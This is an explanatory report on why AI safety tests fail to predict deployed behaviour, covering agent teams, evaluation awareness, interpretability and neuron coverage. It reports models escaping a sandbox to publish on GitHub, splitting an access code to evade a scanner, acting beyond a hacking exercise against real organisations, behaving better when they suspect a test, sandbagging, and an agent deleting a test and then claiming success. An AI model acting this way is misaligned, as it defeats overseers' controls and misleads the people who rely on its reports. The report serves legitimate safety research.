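Use can also change after a good test, most simply when a model is given a new tool. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave the model Claude Mythos 5 live internet access. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic, it went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Tests on a closed network could not have produced those effects. AISI no longer allows internet access as standard in this kind of test, which is safer but makes the tests less like the work of an agent that has such access.

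Tasks are also often longer in use than in testing. If an agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of doing something harmful at each step, it has a 0.2% chance of doing so at least once in a task of 20 steps and a 39% chance in a task of 5,000. A tester could calculate the risk of a long task from short tests if the risk per step stayed the same, but it may not.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, staff saw failures that the existing tests had missed, and they paused access. In one case, the model was told to post its results only to Slack. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (the isolated environment that restricted its access), then published the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions. In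 another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access code, so it split the code in two and rejoined the pieces later.

More steps only partly explain these failures. A model that stops early never makes a tenth attempt to get round a restriction, so testing it cannot show what would happen on that attempt. OpenAI also found that its models retained instructions less well in long tasks. It turned the incidents into new tests, and reports that models which improved on those tests also behaved more safely in use. This supports basing tests on real incidents, although such tests can only be written after the incidents happen.

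Users' behavior changes too. Suppose a particular phrase makes a model give a forbidden answer 90% of the time, and only one request in ten million contains it. If someone posts the phrase online and it starts appearing in one request in 1,000, the failures it causes rise from about one in 11 million requests to about one in 1,100, even though the model is the same one the developer tested.

### From one agent to a team

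Developers increasingly run several agents together. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) examined whether a test of one agent predicts how a team will behave. They gave the same programming tasks to a single agent and to a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. All nine agents ran on the same model. The experiment covered five Anthropic models, with a median of about 30 runs for each combination of model and arrangement.

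In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching the required 27 would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals and had to choose between them.

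The team running on Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, produced programs that caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's programs, which means about 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On the second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore could not have predicted a team's behaviour from the single agent's score, or even from the gap on another task.

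Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had a language model read the records of each run and note whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. The gap on the sepsis task averaged 24 points across the five models, and accounting for these three behaviours reduced it by 84%, to about 4 points. The explanation was weaker for the news task, where it held consistently only for Opus 4.7. The model that read the records also had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its judgements, although it had to quote evidence for them.

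How the team was organised also mattered. Asking agents to review one another's work or giving them a group chat did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and put one programmer in charge of the whole program's safety. A test of one team may therefore not represent a team that is organised differently, even if both have the same model and number of agents.

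All five models came from Anthropic, and the tasks deliberately set safety against cost or popularity. The gaps show how the teams resolved that conflict, not how often teams fail in everyday work.

### When a model suspects a test

Even a test that copies the tools, tasks and users exactly may differ from use, because the model may recognize that it is probably being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. It may appear in the model's answer or in its reasoning (the text that many models write before answering), or it may be detectable only inside the network.

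This is another problem with the sample of tests. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests but classifies 960 of them as probable tests. If its behaviour depends on that classification, only the other 40 are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't classify its input as a probable test. The upper bound on the failure rate in such use rises from 0.3% to about 7%.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The figure does not measure how often the model was sure of this or behaved differently as a result. It also cannot show that the model distinguishes tests from real use, because a model that suspected a test everywhere would score just as high.

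Anthropic used a different measure in its November 2026 report on the same model. In an automated audit, an investigator with tools for reading the network's internal activity examined each conversation, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant the judge saw a link between the awareness and a particular choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of conversations, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The 43% and the 96% do not conflict, because they come from different tests and count different things.

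Models seem to have such thoughts far less often in conversations with real users. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, studies reasoning about grading or monitoring that lies outside the task itself. Reviewers confirmed such reasoning in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with a coding agent and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. In five tests designed to tempt models into misbehaviour, it often appeared in more than half of the answers. These figures come from different models and cover only reasoning that the models wrote down, but they suggest that tests and use can differ in this respect as sharply as the short and long requests in the first example.

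### Recognising a test and acting on it

If a model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, its test results still reflect how it behaves in use, even if it recognises every test. How often a model recognises tests therefore matters less than how much recognition changes its behaviour.

OpenAI's March study shows why nobody can infer how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test from how often it recognises one. The study followed o3 from a late stage of training to its release. In a test of whether the model would falsify records, the share of answers that mentioned grading or monitoring fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test of whether it would deliberately do badly to avoid restrictions, the share rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. The first result could mean that training gave the model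 better reasons for behaving well, or that it taught the model not to write its suspicions down. OpenAI was still working on a way to tell these apart.

A more direct method is to change only what the model believes about the test. The LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a coding exercise that tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line was added to the prompt to tell the model that the exercise was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had little effect on the older Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The test covered one exercise and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that had exploitable flaws, so its good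 behaviour in obvious traps may not carry over to normal work.

Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared OpenAI models' behaviour in safety tests with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. The tests were long tasks in which an agent came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gaps were largest in the models that most often stated the test's purpose incorrectly.

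Hsu and Arnesen then changed the instructions. Telling the models only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Stating the correct purpose of the test raised the success rate substantially, and stating a wrong purpose lowered it. The stated purpose changed GPT-6.1 Sol's score by as much as 74 percentage points. For example, an agent that believes a test measures persistence, when it actually measures respect for restrictions, may push past a warning that it would have obeyed for a real user.

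This finding may fit with peralice's, because a line about measuring "agent behaviour" hints at the test's purpose as well as revealing that it is a test. In both experiments, the same model scored very differently on the same task depending on a sentence that real users would hardly ever write. Neither score is necessarily the right estimate for real use.

Testers can agree on a good result but disagree about its cause. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and AISI found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested after the hacking incident, and that newer models behaved better. They disagree on whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of the test. Better training should carry over to real use, but good behaviour that depends on noticing a test may not.

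Examining real use directly avoids much of this uncertainty. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring in around 2% of them, and severe cases of overstating success about as often. One agent deleted a test it could not convert, then announced that it had converted the whole set. The sessions came from a public dataset and from the research organisation Transluce's own work, so the rates may differ for other users. Studying real use also detects failures only after they have happened, when they may already have caused harm.

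## Why can the parts of a network not be tested separately?

Testing a whole network shows how it behaved in the situations that came up in the tests. Testing its parts could show more, because engineers can trust a machine in situations they never tried if every part works correctly and fits the others.

Unit tests provide this benefit only if each part has a boundary, so that a tester can control its inputs and observe its outputs, and a specification that defines which outputs are correct. The parts must also combine by a rule that makes the whole correct when every part is correct.

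A program that looks up names in a list can have all three. One function sorts the list, and another finds a name by repeatedly halving the sorted list. The first function's specification guarantees the sorted list that the second's requires. If both functions meet their specifications, the lookup works for any list of names, so nobody has to test the two together on every list.

Ordinary engineering can fail at the joins too. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program produced figures in pound-force seconds and another read them as newton-seconds. But a written specification called for newton-seconds, so investigators could tell which program was wrong. The parts of a neural network have no such document:

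| Part | Can a tester run it alone? | What says which output is right? | What breaks the step from parts to whole? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Yes | Nothing, though researchers can describe what many neurons do | Neurons add to and cancel one another |
| Layer | Yes | Nothing | The next layer may undo some of its output |
| Attention head | Yes | Nothing, though some heads have a known role in a narrow task | Later parts adjust when the head changes |
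| Learned feature | Only after a second method has extracted it | A label that someone gave it afterwards | Features interfere, and the extraction leaves some activity out |

These limits apply inside a network trained as a whole. Developers can test larger components separately if each has its own job. A filter that screens a chatbot's answers for weapon-making instructions is often a separate network, and testers can measure how many such answers it misses. Programmers can also write unit tests for the code that multiplies a network's matrices.

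### Running a part and judging its output

Anyone who has a network's weights can copy out one neuron, feed it numbers and check the arithmetic. This would expose a faulty chip or a programming error, but a network can mistake a cyclist for a shadow even when every neuron computes its output correctly.

Suppose a small network detects two conditions, *a* and *b*, each of which is 1 when present and 0 when absent. A neuron computes ReLU(*a* + *b*), and an alarm sounds if the result is above 1.5. If a tester tries each condition separately, the neuron outputs 1 both times and the alarm stays silent. When both conditions are present, the neuron outputs 2 and the alarm sounds. If the alarm then stops a machine for no good reason, the system has failed even though no part malfunctioned. A tester can't judge whether 2 is an acceptable output without knowing what the alarm does with it.

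Separate tests are not enough because non-linear steps such as ReLU have a threshold. If every step in a network were linear, its response to any combination of conditions would follow from its responses to each one alone. A tester could then predict the response to every combination of 1,000 on-off features from 1,001 tests, one with everything off and one for each feature. Testers cannot use this shortcut because networks owe their abilities to their non-linear steps.

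A computer could easily test all 499,500 pairs of a thousand on-off features, but those tests would also miss the alarm if it had three inputs and a threshold of 2.5. The thousand features have about 10³⁰¹ combinations in all. Most would never occur, since only a few features are usually active at once, but even choosing 20 active features out of 1,000 allows about 3 × 10⁴¹ combinations.

### Features that share neurons

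Features would be easiest to test separately if each had its own neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies how a network can store more features than it has neurons, an arrangement called superposition. Features then have to share neurons, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

Their toy network squeezes a list of *n* feature values, *x*, into a shorter list of *m* numbers, *h*, and then tries to recover the original:

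*h* = *Wx*, and then *y* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Here *W* is a table of weights, *W*ᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, and *b* is a list of biases. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to bring *y* as close as possible to *x*. Each feature gets a direction in the space of *h*. As *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) explains, these directions can all be at right angles to one another if the network represents no more than *m* features, but some must overlap if it represents more.

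Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features of unequal importance and two numbers to store them in. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

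An ideal pentagon illustrates how this affects separate tests. Each feature's direction has length 1, and each bias is −0.31. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with value 1 adds 0.309 to each neighbour's reading, and the bias is just large enough to cancel that.

| Features present | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
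| 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network passes when a tester tries any of the five features alone or any two neighbours together. But when features 1 and 3 appear together, it misses both and reports feature 2, which is absent. The same happens with every pair that are not neighbours, so five of the ten pairs fail.

If each of five features is present in 10% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more appear together in about 8% of inputs. If each is present in 1% of inputs, that falls to about 0.1%. Superposition helps in training because features rarely appear together, and for the same reason testers can easily miss the inputs where they do.

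Wider layers reduce the interference. A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), reports that reading features back with a single linear step that works for every combination requires a width that grows almost as fast as the square of the number of features present at once, while a more complex calculation can work with a width that grows only in proportion to that number.

It is uncertain how much of this happens in large language models. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" which of their findings would carry over to real networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still calls superposition a hypothesis for large language models, because a neuron may respond to several things for reasons other than superposition.

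Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to look for features that share neurons. This second network re-expresses a layer's activity as a few active features from a long list. It can find readable features even where there is no superposition, so finding them does not prove that the network uses superposition. It also leaves part of the layer's activity unexplained, and tests of the extracted features do not cover that part.

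Elhage and colleagues also found it hard to define a feature. They considered defining it as any function of the input, any property that people can understand, or any property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They preferred the last definition, though they admitted that it is slightly circular. A tester who wants to check features one by one therefore first has to choose a definition.

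### Parts that make up for missing parts

Another way to examine a part is ablation, which means removing or overwriting it to see what changes. If the network does worse, the part presumably mattered, but a lack of change does not show that the part is unimportant.

Suppose one part of a network produces an answer, and a backup part produces the same answer only when the main part doesn't. Removing either part alone leaves the answer unchanged, so a tester who removes one part at a time would conclude that neither matters. But if the tester removes both, the network no longer produces the answer.

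In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found something similar in a language model with 7 billion weights. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they measured how much each layer directly added to the score of the model's chosen word. They then replaced the layer's output with its output from other prompts and measured how far that word's final score fell.

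The researchers expected ablating a layer to lower the final score by at least the layer's direct contribution, since ablation also deprives later layers of information they use. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more. The effect was strongest in the middle layers, where changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. If a middle layer added 2 points, ablating it would lower the final score by only about 0.6 points.

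Backups were only part of the explanation. Some later layers normally reduce the score of the leading word, and they reduced it less once the layer that had raised it was removed. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, which was the cause proposed in an earlier theory. Dropout switches off parts of a network at random during training and so rewards spare capacity.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for the same effect in single attention heads, using ordinary text instead of a narrow set of facts. In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word. If ablating the head lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3.

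Rushing and Nanda found such self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied from word to word. For the same head, it could range from almost nothing to more than the head's whole contribution, in which case the model did better without the head. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from a routine step that rescales the network's internal values to a standard size. When a head's contribution disappears, this step can enlarge everything that remains.

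The result also depends on how the tester removes the head. Setting its output to zero, to its average value, or to its output on unrelated text can give different results. In one small model, zeroing a head sometimes raised the score of the correct word even though the head had been supporting that word.

Self-repair is therefore a problem for safety tests that use ablation. If a tester disables a head that seems to recognise dangerous requests and the model still refuses them, the head may have played no role, or other parts may have taken over. McGrath and colleagues warn that more important components are more likely to withstand ablation. Removing parts in pairs would expose a single backup, but a model with 1,000 heads has 499,500 pairs, and there may be more than one backup. Ablation still gives some information because the repair is usually incomplete.

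Layers also correct one another in an intact network. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to a model's internal values, using about 100,000 tokens of text. Each pair's score could range from 1, if both layers pushed in the same direction, to −1, if they pushed in opposite directions. Unrelated layers would score about 0. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, and some reached −0.4. Layers further apart did not usually oppose each other.

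Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of the first layer's output to check that the next layer was responding to it. Doubling the output made the next layer oppose it more, and reducing it weakened the opposition. The next layer reversed some components of the output almost completely and strengthened others.

One possible explanation is that a layer produces several interpretations and the next layer removes those that do not fit. At "202" in the number 1,808,202, a layer might produce hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next layer would keep only the right one. Patrawala and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. If it is correct, a unit test that counted a wrong interpretation as an error would fail a layer that was working properly, because the network relies on the next layer to remove that interpretation.

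### Choosing better parts

Neurons, attention heads and layers are parts of the network's design, and they may not match the steps of its reasoning. Some researchers therefore look for other units that would be easier to understand and perhaps to test.

Anthropic's circuit tracing, published in 2025, partly replaces a model with a more readable copy built from learned features, then graphs which features influenced which others on a given prompt. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model activated features for Texas and then produced "Austin". When the researchers swapped the Texas features for those of California, it answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the graph had found a real intermediate step. But *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried. Each graph also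 covers only one prompt, so the Dallas graph doesn't show how the model handles the same question about Houston.

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, and looks for a split in which each input needs only a few components. Researchers at Apollo Research first demonstrated it in 2025 on toy networks built so that the correct split was known. Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, predicted on The Cognitive Revolution podcast (episode *Thinking in Silico*) that it would be useful for attention heads, with other methods used for the rest of the network.

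Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the network itself simpler. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained language models with most of their weights fixed at zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections. They then removed everything a model did not need for a simple task, such as closing a quotation in Python code with the right kind of quotation mark. The remaining circuit was often small enough for people to follow from start to finish.

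Fewer connections make separate tests much more practical. A neuron with five on-off inputs has only 32 possible input combinations, so a tester can run them all, but would still need to know which outputs are right. The sparser models were also less capable for their size, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than the most capable language models have.

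### The argument that neurons are readable already

In late 2026, several researchers argued that ordinary neurons are much easier to understand than the theory of superposition suggests. The best-known statement of this view is Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which Goodfire published in October. Cammarata helped find some of the early evidence for superposition and now thinks the field misread it.

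A famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cats and cars, which seemed unrelated. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both (*Media Monitor*, 2026, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review). Cammarata also blames the classifier's design for the confusing neurons in its last layer. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

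For language models, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, as two "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. These figures depend on what counts as one job and on how weak a response has to be before the auditor ignores it. Even so, the share understood is far larger than the 1.7% of neurons that an OpenAI project started by Cammarata could interpret in 2023.

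Other work from 2026 supports this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time about 1% of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

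Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. The model they tested has blocks of neurons called experts and uses only some of them for each token. The team kept the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in these blocks and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's average prediction error by only 2.9%. A description of the network based on its strong activations may therefore leave out little that matters for ordinary text. But an average can hide large errors on a few inputs, and the weak activations might matter most in unusual cases.

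The result may also be less informative about larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold, so tracing a single prediction in the largest model would mean following far more neurons.

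*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch. It also reports an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure does not necessarily conflict with Cammarata's 90%, because researchers could identify most of a network's parts without knowing how they work together.

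The findings weaken the older claim that most neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things and so can't be interpreted. If they hold up, a tester can isolate a neuron and usually say what it does. The tester still needs to know when the neuron's output is wrong, and how to tell whether 100 correct neurons will together produce a correct sentence.

### Does a description give a pass-or-fail test?

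Tigges and colleagues come closest to writing specifications for neurons. They had AI agents run experiments on each neuron and describe it in ordinary language. Using only the description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also estimate how strongly the neuron would respond to each word. Replacing an ablated neuron with these estimates undid 73% of the damage that the method could have repaired. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

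These are demanding tests of the descriptions, but they do not test whether the neurons are correct. One neuron in the study responds mainly to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. A tester who had written "responds to Colorado" and then saw it respond to a tornado would correct the description. The tester could not call the neuron faulty, because nobody had required it to respond only to Colorado.

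Whether a neuron's output is good also depends on the context. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that makes the word "John" more likely both in a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel and in an unrelated prompt about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. If the same neuron became active in a question about who wrote the third Gospel, it would make a wrong answer more likely, but the model would still correctly answer "Luke" if the effects of other neurons outweighed it.

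Even good descriptions of individual neurons may not produce a good prediction about the whole network. Suppose a behaviour depends on 100 neurons, and each description is right 95% of the time, independently of the others. All 100 would be right only about 0.6% of the time. Real errors are probably not independent, and a network may still work well when a few neurons do something unexpected, but someone would have to show which errors it tolerates. Some researchers are trying to build proofs about whole networks from explanations of their parts, which would provide the missing rule for combining those explanations into a prediction about the whole.

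A part of a network can have a pass-or-fail test if someone gives it a task. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used selected neurons as detectors of harmful text. A tester can measure such a detector's failure rate on labelled examples. The neurons generally beat searches for keywords or similar text, but usually did worse than classifiers trained for the purpose. Passing this test shows that a neuron is a good detector, but the model may still comply with a harmful request that it recognises perfectly.

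Testers can also compare a part with its earlier version. If a developer gives a model further training, testers can look for new behaviour by examining the neurons that changed most. Shone and Dunlap found that such comparisons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in altered models. Regression tests in ordinary software similarly check whether an update has changed something that used to work, but with a network, a person has to decide whether the change is bad.

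Examining a network's internals can also correct a misleading test of the whole network. Shone and Dunlap studied models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking. Most of the training methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it, but a tester who saw only the models' lower scores on questions about it would have thought it was gone.

### The unexplained remainder

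Even if Cammarata's estimates are right, 2–4% of neuron poles remain unexplained, which would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles in a network with a million neurons. Arora and colleagues needed only about 100 neurons to control subject-verb agreement. The unexplained part would therefore be large enough to contain a behaviour of that size, but this does not show that it contains anything dangerous. A harmful behaviour might also need many more neurons.

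As with test inputs, random sampling can put an upper limit on the share of uninspected parts that are harmful. If auditors inspect 300 randomly chosen neurons and find none with a harmful role, they can use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the neurons are harmful. In a network with a million neurons, that could still be as many as 10,000. To lower the limit to 100, they would have to inspect 30,000 neurons and find no harmful ones, which automated agents may be able to do.

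Recognising a harmful role is harder. Neurons for chemical names, quantities and step-by-step instructions would each look harmless, and a model needs all three to answer school chemistry questions. The same neurons could take part in an answer about nerve gas. An auditor who checked each neuron separately would miss the danger, because it would lie in the combination.

If circuit tracing works for a quarter of prompts, those are probably the ones the model answers with simpler reasoning. A developer who finds nothing alarming in that quarter therefore cannot assume the same is true of the rest.

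Most descriptions of neurons also come from ordinary text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong writer testingthewaters (2026) points out that a main reason for studying the inside of models was to anticipate bad behaviour in unexpected situations. A neuron's description may be accurate for a billion familiar sentences but wrong for the strange prompt that causes a failure. Checking for this means running strange prompts, which brings back the problem of choosing test inputs.

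Partial explanations are more useful for questions about a particular event. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted much of its effort away from its long-term aim of breaking whole models down into understandable components. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as detecting bad intentions that a model does not write down and tracing the causes of incidents. An investigator who wants to know why an agent attacked a real computer only needs to explain that one run, which can be done without accounting for every neuron in the model.

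## Do coverage measures show when a network has been tested enough?

Coverage measures for neural networks, an idea borrowed from ordinary software, start by recording whether any test has activated each neuron. Testers can record this even when they cannot say what a neuron should do. If such a measure worked as a stopping rule, a tester could add inputs until coverage reached a target and then declare the network ready.

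### Why code coverage does not carry over

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that misbehaves only when its input is the hexadecimal number deadbeef. If the program accepts any 32-bit number, a random test has about a one-in-4.3-billion chance of triggering the fault. Code coverage would show that no test had run the lines that handle this number. A programmer could then read the condition, enter the number and see the failure.

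A network's code has hardly any branches that depend on the input, so any input runs nearly all of it. Pei and colleagues ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of 15 networks, including image classifiers, steering networks and malware detectors. The ten inputs executed every line of each network's Python code.

### Counting active neurons

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead of lines. Huang and colleagues describe the result, neuron coverage, as the counterpart of statement coverage. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold *t* for at least one test:

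neuron coverage = (number of neurons with an output above *t* in at least one test) / (total number of neurons)

The same ten inputs covered at most a third of the neurons in any network when outputs were rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and the threshold was set at 0.75. In three large image classifiers, they covered between 0.3% and 1.5%. Neuron coverage can therefore differ between test sets that have the same code coverage.

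It can also reach 100% while an obvious failure remains. Suppose a network has four hidden neurons that detect a nose, eyes, wheels and the colour red, each with an output of 0 or 1. Its face score is nose + eyes, its car score is wheels + 3 × red, and it outputs the label with the higher score.

| Input | Nose | Eyes | Wheels | Red | Face score | Car score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
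| Pale face | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | face |
| Red car | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | car |
| Clown | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | car (wrong) |

The pale face and the red car activate all four neurons, and the network classifies both correctly. It fails on the clown because a nose and the colour red occur together, which happens in neither test. The two tests produce only two of the 16 possible on-off combinations of the four neurons. Pei and colleagues use a clown's red nose as an example of what random tests would miss, but tests can also miss it while reaching full neuron coverage. In real networks, a neuron that stores several features in superposition counts as covered after responding to any one of them.

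### What DeepXplore found, and what coverage contributed

DeepXplore, the program that introduced neuron coverage, searches for failures without a person to check the answers. It needs at least two networks trained for the same task, and treats a disagreement between them as a sign that at least one is wrong. It starts from an input that all the networks assign to the same class, *c*, and uses gradients to change the input so as to increase

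(the other networks' confidence in *c*) − *λ*₁ × (one chosen network's confidence in *c*) + *λ*₂ × (the output of a neuron that no test has activated yet)

The constants *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set the balance between these aims. DeepXplore allows only certain changes, such as darkening the whole picture or blocking a small rectangle of it. One steering network correctly turned left at a bend, but turned right and into the guardrail when the picture was slightly darker. On average, DeepXplore produced a failure within a second on a laptop. It cannot detect a mistake that all the networks share.

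Most of this success came from the search for disagreement. Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on handwritten digits with and without the coverage term, three times each, from 2,000 starting images. The term reduced the number of disagreements found by 10% to 14% and raised neuron coverage by just over one percentage point. It also left the altered images 7% to 30% further from their starting images, which Pei and colleagues interpret as greater diversity. A tester may well prefer fewer, more varied failures to many copies of one. But this distance also increases when the program simply darkens an image more, so it doesn't measure how many different faults the search exposed.

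DeepXplore's own results also undermine 100% neuron coverage as a target. The ordinary test set of 10,000 PDF files activated every neuron in three networks that detect malicious PDFs. Yet for each network, DeepXplore found between 789 and 1,253 inputs on which the three disagreed. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) also reports failures in unusual cases after neuron coverage reached 100%.

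### Finer measures

One response is to make full coverage harder to reach. Ma and Juefei-Xu (2018) introduced several finer measures with a system called DeepGauge. Suppose a neuron's output ranged from 0 to 10 on the training data. Multisection coverage divides that range into equal sections and counts how many the tests reach, so if there are ten sections, covering this neuron takes at least ten tests. Boundary coverage records whether tests have pushed the neuron below 0 or above 10, and strong activation coverage records only values above 10. Top-*k* coverage counts the neurons that have been among the *k* most active in their layer.

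Most of these measures take each neuron's range from the training data. If neither the training pictures nor the test pictures of a driving system contain snow, the tests can still reach every section of every neuron's range. Full boundary coverage requires inputs that push each neuron outside its training range. Realistic inputs may never do that for some neurons, so a tester cannot know what score to expect from a thorough test set.

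All of these measures can miss the clown failure because they are based on individual neurons. Measures based on pairs of neurons would expose it, since they require a test in which the nose and red neurons are both active, but they can still miss a failure that depends on three or more neurons.

### Borrowing a rule from aviation

Engineers of the most critical aircraft software use a stricter rule called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). They must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate it with the decision "(*a* > 3 or *b* = 0) and *c* ≠ 4":

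| Test | *a* > 3 | *b* = 0 | *c* ≠ 4 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in the first condition and have different outcomes, so that condition affects the outcome by itself. Tests 3 and 4 show the same for the second condition, and tests 1 and 4 show it for the third. Four tests are enough, although the three conditions have eight combinations.

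Sun and colleagues treat each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. Their main measure, sign-sign coverage, counts pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. Two tests cover a pair if, from one test to the other, the first neuron switches on or off, no other neuron in its layer switches, and the second neuron also switches. In the toy network from Huang and colleagues' survey, the inputs (1, −0.1) and (0, −0.1) cover one such pair. The first layer's outputs go from 3.9, 0.2 and 0 to 0, 0.2 and 0, and the first neuron in the second layer drops from 6.4 to 0.

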